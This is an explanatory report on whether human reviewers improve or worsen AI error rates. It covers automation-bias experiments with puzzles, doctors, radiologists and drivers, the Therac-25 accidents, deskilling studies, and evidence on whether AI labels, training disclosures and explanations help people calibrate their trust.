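To test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers have given them an AI that is sometimes wrong and counted how often they notice. The results matter most to anyone who wants to leave the final decision to a human, because an approval step helps only if the AI and the reviewer together make fewer errors than the AI alone.

### What a reviewer adds and takes away

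Reviewers can do harm as well as good, because they sometimes overrule an AI that was right. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and q the chance that the reviewer's replacement is itself wrong. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + e·d·q + (1 − e)·f·q

The first term covers errors the reviewer misses, the second covers errors the reviewer catches but replaces with another error, and the third covers correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong.

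Suppose the AI gets 1 per cent of its outputs wrong (e), and reviewers catch 50 per cent of those errors (d), override 2 per cent of the correct outputs (f) and get 20 per cent of their replacements wrong (q). Out of 10,000 outputs, the AI gets 100 wrong. The reviewers miss 50 of these and get the replacement wrong for 10 of the other 50. They also override 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs and replace about 40 of those with wrong answers. That leaves about 100 errors, or 1.0 per cent, so the review has not lowered the error rate.

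| What changes from the example | Error rate of the AI alone | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1.0% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of errors | 1% | 0.76% |
| Reviewers override only 0.5% of correct outputs | 1% | 0.70% |
| Only 5% of replacements are wrong | 1% | 0.62% |
| Reviewers catch only 20% of errors | 1% | 1.24% |
| The AI is worse | 5% | 3.4% |
| The AI is better | 0.1% | 0.46% |

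The same reviewers improve a poor AI but make a very good one more than four times worse. With e at 1 per cent and q at 20 per cent, the share of errors they catch must be about 25 times the share of correct outputs they override for them to break even.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. A reviewer who misses small slips but stops an instruction that would black out a city is worth having, even if the error rate stays the same. The formula also uses a single value of q, which suits decisions with several acceptable answers, such as a power station's output. If the only choice is to block a payment or let it through, overriding a correct decision always produces an error and overriding a wrong one always fixes it. In the example, review would then raise the error rate from 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

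### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. At the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

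People who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones, so d in the formula was about 20 per cent and f about 7 per cent. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They were also more confident than the people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

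The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. More than half the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first, so many who adopted it would probably have reached it alone. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent better measures the harm, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

When Shaw and Nave limited people to 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy fell, but they found no reliable sign that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. In a third experiment, some people got a small bonus for each correct answer and immediate feedback on whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group, and also accepted slightly more of its correct ones. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and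 the feedback together, nobody can tell which of them helped. Grid operators get rapid feedback when an error disturbs the frequency, but none when an error only reduces the reserve.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Doctors have also followed bad AI advice, in a task closer to professional work than puzzles are. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises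 research for doctors.

The doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice with errors on three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect how much good advice helps, and the trial cannot show whether doctors with an unreliable AI do worse than doctors with none.

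*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. No hospital would knowingly keep a tool that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, but the opening run of correct answers does resemble how staff come to trust a real one.

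Experts elsewhere are also somewhat less likely to be misled by an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong label from an AI made the wrong decision 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for members of the public. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that analysed right and wrong advice separately. In these studies, experts and more self-confident participants were harder to mislead.

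Some groups defer to AI less than others. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts its results with those of Küper and colleagues, who found in 2025 that 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and mostly trusted themselves.

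These experiments mostly measure how many errors people catch. The most useful figures on the damage reviewers do come from *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, in which clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's answer and could then change their minds. Across 1,300 assessments they corrected 384 of their own errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, so the AI helped them a great deal. Rejecting the AI's answer did much less good. In the 104 cases where they disagreed with the AI and rejected its answer, their final diagnosis was right only 33 times. They therefore corrected 33 of the AI's errors but may have rejected up to 71 correct answers, which makes q about 68 per cent, far above the 20 per cent in the example.

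This fits an older and broader result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI outperformed people. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their AI was much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, better AI has made human review less useful in more places. The Swedish mammography trial doesn't contradict this, because it had no group that relied on AI alone.

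### Looking without acting

Most of these participants were given an answer to judge, but a control-room operator may have to notice, after a long quiet period, that the automation is not going to act when it should. Trent Victor of Volvo and his colleagues studied this problem with 106 drivers on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). The drivers supervised a car that steered and braked by itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid.

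In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking straight at it. They crashed despite reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Some never put their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to understand that they need to act, and that watching the road is not enough. A control-room monitor that tracks operators' eyes could therefore show no problem until the accident.

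A clear request to take over makes a large difference. In another test-track experiment, the car alerted drivers to take over before roadworks came into view, and none crashed. But an AI can only request help with problems it detects.

### When confirmation becomes a keystroke

The Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that contained no AI, shows how an approval step can remain formally in place after it has stopped working. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, as Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner recount in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

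The original design made operators set up the treatment in the therapy room and then type the same details at a console outside, so a mistake in either place would produce a mismatch. Operators complained that this took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy each value by pressing the return key. They could then confirm the whole treatment with a quick series of keystrokes, without checking each value.

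The machine also stopped often, showing cryptic error messages that were usually harmless. Operators could resume by pressing P, for "proceed". In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator corrected a typing mistake and pressed return through the remaining fields. Her speed triggered a hidden software fault. The machine delivered a huge overdose, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that suggested it had delivered too little radiation. Her training had given her the impression that an overdose was virtually impossible. She pressed P, as she had many times before, and the patient received a second overdose. He died five months later.

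Calling this carelessness would be unfair, because the operator had no information that distinguished this stop from the harmless ones. In the formula, d and f are both zero for someone who approves everything, so the error rate after review is still e. A log of 10,000 approvals and no refusals is consistent with a perfect AI, but also with a reviewer who approves everything.

### Performance without the AI

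Fading skill would affect the formula in two ways, since people who can no longer do a task will probably catch fewer errors and make poor corrections. If q doubled to 40 per cent in the original example, review would raise the error rate from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

The best-known evidence of such a loss of skill among professionals comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After that, doctors used the AI on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent)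 before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The cause of the decline is unclear because the centres did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The decline remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

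Two details make other explanations, such as workload or patient mix, more plausible. First, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, below the earlier 28.4 per cent, although that difference could be due to chance. Something that made adenomas harder to find in every patient would produce this result, but doctors who had stopped searching carefully might also do worse with the AI. Second, the decline was largest in the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

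If the decline is real, three months seems too short for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. A change in attention is more likely. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when an AI marked growths for them. A change in attention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but it would also mean regular practice without AI is not enough to prevent the decline, since these doctors were still doing almost half their procedures without it.

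A longer study found no decline in how well doctors detected adenomas without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at detection before the installation kept a high rate without AI. This study was not randomised either, and the hospital may have had unusually careful staff. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and said that better studies must determine whether the effect is genuine.

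Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about beginners and brief tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments (585 participants after exclusions), those who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, against 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference between these users may partly reflect differences that already existed between them.

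*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it. These results support the worry that new operators who train alongside AI will learn less, but they provide little evidence about whether experienced operators forget what they already know.

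### Patriot and AEGIS

The same technology can produce different mistakes in different organisations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify a threat and fire at it without human input, but also have modes in which a person decides.

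The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, and critics said the training relied on rote drills. Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which encouraged trust in it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was set to require human confirmation, and the operator confirmed the wrong target.

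The Navy relies on several trained sailors to help identify each aircraft, and a 1991 manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. But in 1988, three years before that manual, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner during a battle, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

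The Patriot operators failed to catch an error, and the Vincennes crew in effect overrode a correct output. The comparison suggests that training and doctrine influence which of these mistakes an organisation is prone to. It can't show how strong that influence is, because Kahn and colleagues have only a few accidents and no count of the times crews intervened correctly. The two services also faced different threats, and the Army preferred the automatic mode because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide.

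### Remedies

One way to keep people thinking is to make them decide before they see the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two related designs, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them ask for it. The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation from the start, but people liked them less.

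Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. If deciding first raised d from 50 to 70 per cent in the example but also raised f from 2 to 4 per cent, the error rate after review would rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. A stronger reason to have operators decide first may be that it keeps them in practice.

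A second remedy is to deliberately put mistakes into AI advice and see whether staff recognise them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such exercises for organisations. Airports already run a similar check by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans. The paper doesn't report a trial of the drills, but there is some evidence from training. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not thoroughly enough. In a live control room, software would have to block any planted instruction that an operator approved. Managers would also need to count how often staff reject good advice, since staff who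 expect planted errors may start to do so.

Giving people less to review should also help. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to monitor an automated system during a simulated flight. The participants were good at noticing its failures when monitoring was their only task. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, they were much worse at it if the automation had been consistently reliable. A utility could require approval for only the 10 per cent of instructions that seem most doubtful, though the benefit would depend on how many of the AI's errors were among them. If those instructions contained 70 per cent of the errors, and operators with more time caught 80 per cent of the errors they saw, the error rate in the example would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Much of the gain would come from operators no longer spoiling correct instructions among the other 90 per cent.

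In the most encouraging recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT that contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial did not test the two aids separately. If most of the improvement came from the traffic light, then doctors benefit from a check by other software, and that check would fail whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

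Even the wording used to describe an AI's accuracy can affect how often people catch its mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images with help from an AI. When its advice was misleading, those told that it was "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told that it was "80% correct" and 29% for those told nothing. The warning did not make people less accurate when the AI was right.

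### From clinics to control rooms

Hardly any of this evidence comes from people who run power grids or payment networks. Airline pilots are among the closest substitutes. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion. In one scenario, Hanover looked suitable but was running out of capacity. Pilots who received an AI's recommendations were six times as likely as pilots who had no AI to choose Hanover without considering the traffic. The confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

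Control room operators should be better at catching the AI's mistakes than the participants in these experiments, because they are experts, work in teams, and have instruments that do not depend on the AI. Offering them several plans instead of a single recommendation may also help, since they have to compare the plans at least a little to choose one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that shows grid operators several plans for relieving an overloaded network and leaves them in full control.

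Other features of these experiments make the published catch rates more likely to be too high than too low for errors that are rare and hard to spot. Experimenters typically make the AI wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of cases so that they have enough errors to count. Errors in a control room may be a hundred times rarer, and people are more likely to miss rare targets. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared half the time, but 30 per cent of targets that appeared once in a hundred images. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes experiments in which overreliance grew with use and was worse on difficult decisions. A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, while an operator may work with the same AI for ten years.

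A control-room trial could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign crews on realistic simulators to work with the AI under an approval rule, to decide before seeing its answer, or to work without it. They would also run the AI alone on the same events. They would plant errors at a realistic rate and measure d, f and q separately. Engineers who don't know which group a decision came from would judge whether each override was right.

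To estimate d to within about 10 percentage points, such a trial would need roughly 100 planted errors in each group. At one planted error per 1,000 recommendations and 300 recommendations per shift, that takes about 333 shifts per group, or nearly four months of round-the-clock work. Most utilities could not spare the staff, so several would have to share the task.

The same trial could test for lost skill if every crew ran the simulator without AI at the start, after six months and after two years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without it. Keeping the two groups separate would be safer for measuring lasting effects, because a crew that lost skills in the first period would still lack them in the second.

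## Whether transparency reduces misplaced trust

Telling reviewers more about an AI could help them catch more of its mistakes. It could also make them wary of everything the AI produces, or reassure them so much that they check less. Researchers have tested labels, training information and explanations, but many measured only whether trust rose or fell, not whether people made better decisions.

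### Why lower trust is not the goal

In a hypothetical example, an AI gets 10 per cent of its outputs wrong, and an operator who overrides it gets 30 per cent of the replacements wrong. The review formula from the previous section gives these results.

| What the operator does | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 90% |
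| Overrides one output in five, regardless of quality | 20% | 20% | 86% |
| Overrides mainly the wrong outputs | 80% | 5% | about 94% |

The operator who overrides one output in five trusts the AI less than the one who accepts everything, and makes more mistakes. Overriding without regard to quality just replaces the AI's error rate with the operator's own. If s is the share of outputs the operator overrides in this way, e the AI's error rate and q the operator's:

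error rate = e + s(q − e)

Here that is 10% + 0.2 × (30% − 10%), or 14%. General wariness therefore helps only if the operator is more accurate than the AI.

The most successful operator in the table overrides only about one output in eight, but chooses well which ones to override. At these error rates, an operator needs to be about four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to break even. A disclosure is useful if it helps people tell wrong outputs from right ones.

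People may also keep using a system they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because they feared the experts would judge them. Similarly, a junior operator may ask a chatbot at three in the morning to avoid waking a senior engineer, even if the chatbot displays a prominent warning.

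### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling a text as AI-generated may not change what people think of its content, even when they believe the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert did, and a third was told nothing about the author. In the first group, 94.6 per cent believed the label. Across all groups, the messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The AI label made no significant difference to this increase, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it.

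Compared with no label, the AI label changed the messages' effect by an estimated 0.11 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label may therefore have weakened the messages slightly, but probably by less than a fifth. This does not show that readers were gullible, because Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages by hand, so a careful reader had no false claims to reject. Describing the AI as an expert may also have given it some authority.

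A larger British experiment did find that an AI label lowered perceived accuracy. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), 3,861 adults from a nationally representative random sample read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4 per cent of the scale's range. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much and were no more worried about misinformation in general.

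The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less among participants who had first read a short description of generative AI, which implies a drop of roughly 0.24 points without the description and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment in mid-2024, when about half the public had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the drop may be smaller now. They did not compare accurate articles with inaccurate ones, so it is unclear whether the lower ratings were an improvement.

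Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, compared people who saw labels on AI-generated pictures in social media posts with people who saw no labels. The 1,354 participants, from the United States and the European Union, judged 24 posts, each a claim with a picture. Half the claims were true and half the pictures were AI-generated, with equal numbers of each combination.

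Labels raised the share of false claims with AI-generated pictures that participants rejected from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. People seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

The overall result was slightly harmful. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is how well people distinguish true claims from false ones:

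sensitivity = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who believes 60 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones has a sensitivity of about 0.5, and someone who cannot tell them apart scores zero. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small difference that was barely statistically significant.

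For one group, the researchers deliberately made a third of the labels wrong, marking human-made pictures as AI-generated or leaving AI-generated ones unmarked. People still followed the labels. They also could not tell whether the labelling system was good: 72 per cent of this group thought afterwards that some AI-generated pictures had lacked a label, compared with 67 per cent of the group whose labels were all correct. Even so, about three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

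In an earlier experiment with news headlines, Altay and Gilardi did not find that labels made people believe unlabelled items more, so this side effect may depend on the material. None of the three experiments tested the label's main use in a control room, which is to stop operators from counting a chatbot's summary of a forecast as a second opinion.

### Trust in the person who used AI

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the person who used it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and that clients' trust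 in graphic designers fell by 20 per cent. Gentler wording, such as adding that a human had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the loss.

The participants were judging the person who used AI, so this isn't evidence that disclosure reduces overreliance on AI. A student may think that an AI marks essays fairly and still think less of a professor who leaves the marking to it. *The transparency dilemma* attributes the effect to legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing the job properly, and finds that the effect goes beyond people's aversion to algorithms. In a control room, staff might lose respect for an engineer who admits that a chatbot wrote a switching plan, but still carry out the plan without checking it.

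This penalty matters to a utility because it gives staff a reason to hide their use of AI, and colleagues can't adjust their trust in a piece of work if they don't know AI was used. Schilke and Reimann found that people are trusted even less if someone else exposes their AI use, so disclosing it may still be safer where discovery is likely. They suggest that workplaces could soften the penalty by treating AI use as normal. This might lead staff to label their AI use more honestly, but they might also begin to pay less attention to the labels.

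*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a small experiment on news articles, measured how often readers checked sources as well as how much they trusted the articles. Checking is closer to what a critical system needs. The 40 participants read articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure reduced their trust, but both kinds led them to check sources more often. If that result holds in larger studies, a short notice could encourage checking without reducing trust, though it would not ensure that people check the articles that most need it.

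### Training data and known limits

Offering information about an AI's training can increase trust even if nobody reads it. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) asked 320 people to rate imaginary decisions about a prison sentence and a meal plan. Some descriptions promised information about the data used to train and test the AI, including its accuracy, and others said this information would not be available. The promise raised average trust in the process from 2.0 to 2.4 on a four-point scale.

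Participants never saw the information, so they could not know whether it was reassuring. A supplier with a badly trained model could make the same promise and presumably win the same trust. Willingness to disclose is therefore weak evidence that a model works. The participants' reaction was still somewhat reasonable, since a company with nothing to hide has less reason to refuse. One participant said that withholding the information made it seem "they are hiding something". Ashoori and Weisz also question whether trust in AI is always desirable.

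In three more recent experiments with 769 participants, Chen, Sundar and Jang (*Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, 2025) showed people the training data for prototypes of an AI that reads emotions from faces. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the unhappy ones mostly Black, so an AI that learned from them might treat race as a clue to emotion.

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants did not notice any bias in the training data. They began to suspect it when they saw the AI make more mistakes with Black faces. Black participants were more likely than white ones to notice the bias in the data, usually when the unhappy faces were Black.

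Knowing what data a model was trained on could still help a utility, because a temperature range is easier to interpret than a set of photographs and a forecasting engineer knows why it matters. But the experiments suggest that a utility should not give operators a description of the data and expect them to work out the consequences. If the data include no temperatures below −3°C and a colder night is expected, someone with the right expertise has to tell operators not to rely on the forecast.

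Good news about training data seems easier to convey than bad news. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled it raised both trust and expectations of fairness. Suppliers choose what to emphasise, so they may advertise reassuring features and leave buyers to find the gaps.

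Telling users about problems with a system can increase their trust in it. *EXMOS* (2024) studied a system that lets users adjust a model's training data, and found that users trusted its predictions more when it showed them problems with the data. Their added trust may have been reasonable, because they could see what had changed after an adjustment. An operator who cannot change the model has less reason to feel reassured.

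In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning about an AI's limits helps. They asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI's output on 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a melanoma score, a map of the areas that had influenced it, and a reliability score showing how well the image matched what the AI had learned from. Before starting, some received only a basic introduction. Others also saw examples of confident outputs, unconfident outputs or both. A final group saw both kinds of example and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result.

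Ventura and colleagues report that disclosing the AI's limits was the only intervention that reliably affected calibration, the match between people's trust and the AI's performance. Surprisingly, the group warned about these limits trusted individual outputs more, averaging about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group given the basic introduction.

The warning may not have caused this difference, because the people who received it had also seen more examples. Their trust was not significantly different from that of people who saw both kinds of example but no warning, which is the fairest comparison. It is also unclear whether the extra trust was justified. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, and the gap between the warned group and the basic group was significant for only three.

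Ventura and colleagues also conclude that people's experience with the AI mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration, while the introduction explained about 3 per cent. Part of this difference arises because calibration compares a person's trust with the AI's accuracy in the cases they saw. If two people both rate their trust at 70, but the AI was right in 70 per cent of one person's cases and 50 per cent of the other's, their trust is off by 0 and 20 points. The cases explained about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained about 5 per cent.

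Participants also didn't find out which outputs were correct, so they had little chance to learn from experience, and the researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. The facial-expression experiments are better evidence that experience matters, because people in them noticed biased results but not biased data. Ventura and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than the accuracy they read about.

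If people give more weight to what they have seen than to what they have read, a written warning about a rare failure will be weakest in the conditions where they most need it. An operator who has seen 1,000 good forecasts on mild nights has a lot of experience that is misleading at −12°C. Simulated failures, like those in the training experiments described in the previous section, may work better because operators experience the failure instead of only reading about it.

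### When explanations persuade

An explanation of a single output could in principle show an operator when to doubt it. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews controlled studies, notes that explanations can increase reliance without improving the decisions people and AI make together. For example, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, so they caught fewer of its errors.

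One likely reason is that an explanation looks like evidence of careful reasoning. A wrong forecast with a chart of temperature, wind and past demand seems better supported than a number alone, although the chart may only show how the model reached the wrong answer. Explanations also take up attention. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well an AI was performing. In another, with 100 people, longer explanations slowed participants and left them less satisfied.

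Defenders of explanations reply that an explanation's value depends on how much effort it saves. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. A grid operator could check a note that "this forecast assumes −2°C at the northern weather station" against a thermometer in seconds, but a list of 40 statistical weights would not make the forecast easier to check.

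Links to sources can serve the same purpose. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that access to sources may help people identify an LLM's wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust in answers that the source barely supports. The Amazon engineer who followed advice from an outdated wiki might have hesitated if a link had shown the date of the page's last update, but a citation without a date could have made the advice look more reliable.

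Designers can also show how certain the AI is about each output. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy with 72 people, trust rose and fell with the AI's confidence scores, as it should if those scores are accurate. But the participants' decisions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they had too little knowledge that the AI lacked. An experienced operator may have more of it, for example knowing that a large factory is closed tonight. Confidence scores can also be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. A model trained on mild winters might give the same confidence score at −12°C as at 5°C.

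The reliability score in the skin-lesion experiment addresses this weakness by estimating whether a case resembles the AI's training data. In one example, the AI gave a lesion a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. Users therefore get a warning about a specific output and do not have to work out for themselves how the training data affects it. But because every participant saw the score, the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

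Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* for largely giving up on explaining opaque models to their users, because explanations produced after the fact often do not match what the model computed. They cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems, which found that most offered only shallow explanations and few let users interact with the system, although interaction improved understanding most. They propose that qualified experts instead verify the AI's outputs against real results and certify its performance.

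The certification proposal in *Beyond Explainable AI* makes sense for an operator who has two minutes to decide and cannot audit a model in that time. But the operator would still not know which of a certified model's outputs are wrong, unless the certificate also states the conditions it covers and the software checks them. *Beyond Explainable AI* is a position paper and does not test whether certification leads people to rely on AI more wisely. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanations can still help developers find faults in a model.

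### The four steps of the argument

The evidence for the four steps of the argument for transparency is uneven.

| Step | Evidence so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about AI cause overtrust | Partly supported, but people also rely on AI they distrust | How much overreliance disappears when professionals have accurate beliefs |
| Training information reveals gaps and biases | Contradicted for most members of the public | Whether engineers can predict failures from it |
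| Labels stop people mistaking AI content for independent human evidence | Partly supported, since most people believe the label | Whether they stop counting AI content as a second opinion |
| Informed people rely on AI more where it is strong and less where it is weak | Contradicted for labels on pictures; mixed for other disclosures | Whether alerts about individual outputs achieve this in critical systems |

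The best support for the last step comes from two experiments in the previous section, the "20% wrong" warning and the traffic light for doctors, which both gave people information about errors. A label instead gives information about origin, and a training summary leaves users to work out the errors themselves.

That is a reason to give operators error rates and warnings about particular outputs first. Training summaries may still be worth keeping, because experiments on the public's trust do not measure how useful the summaries are to engineers or accident investigators.

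### A trial with operators

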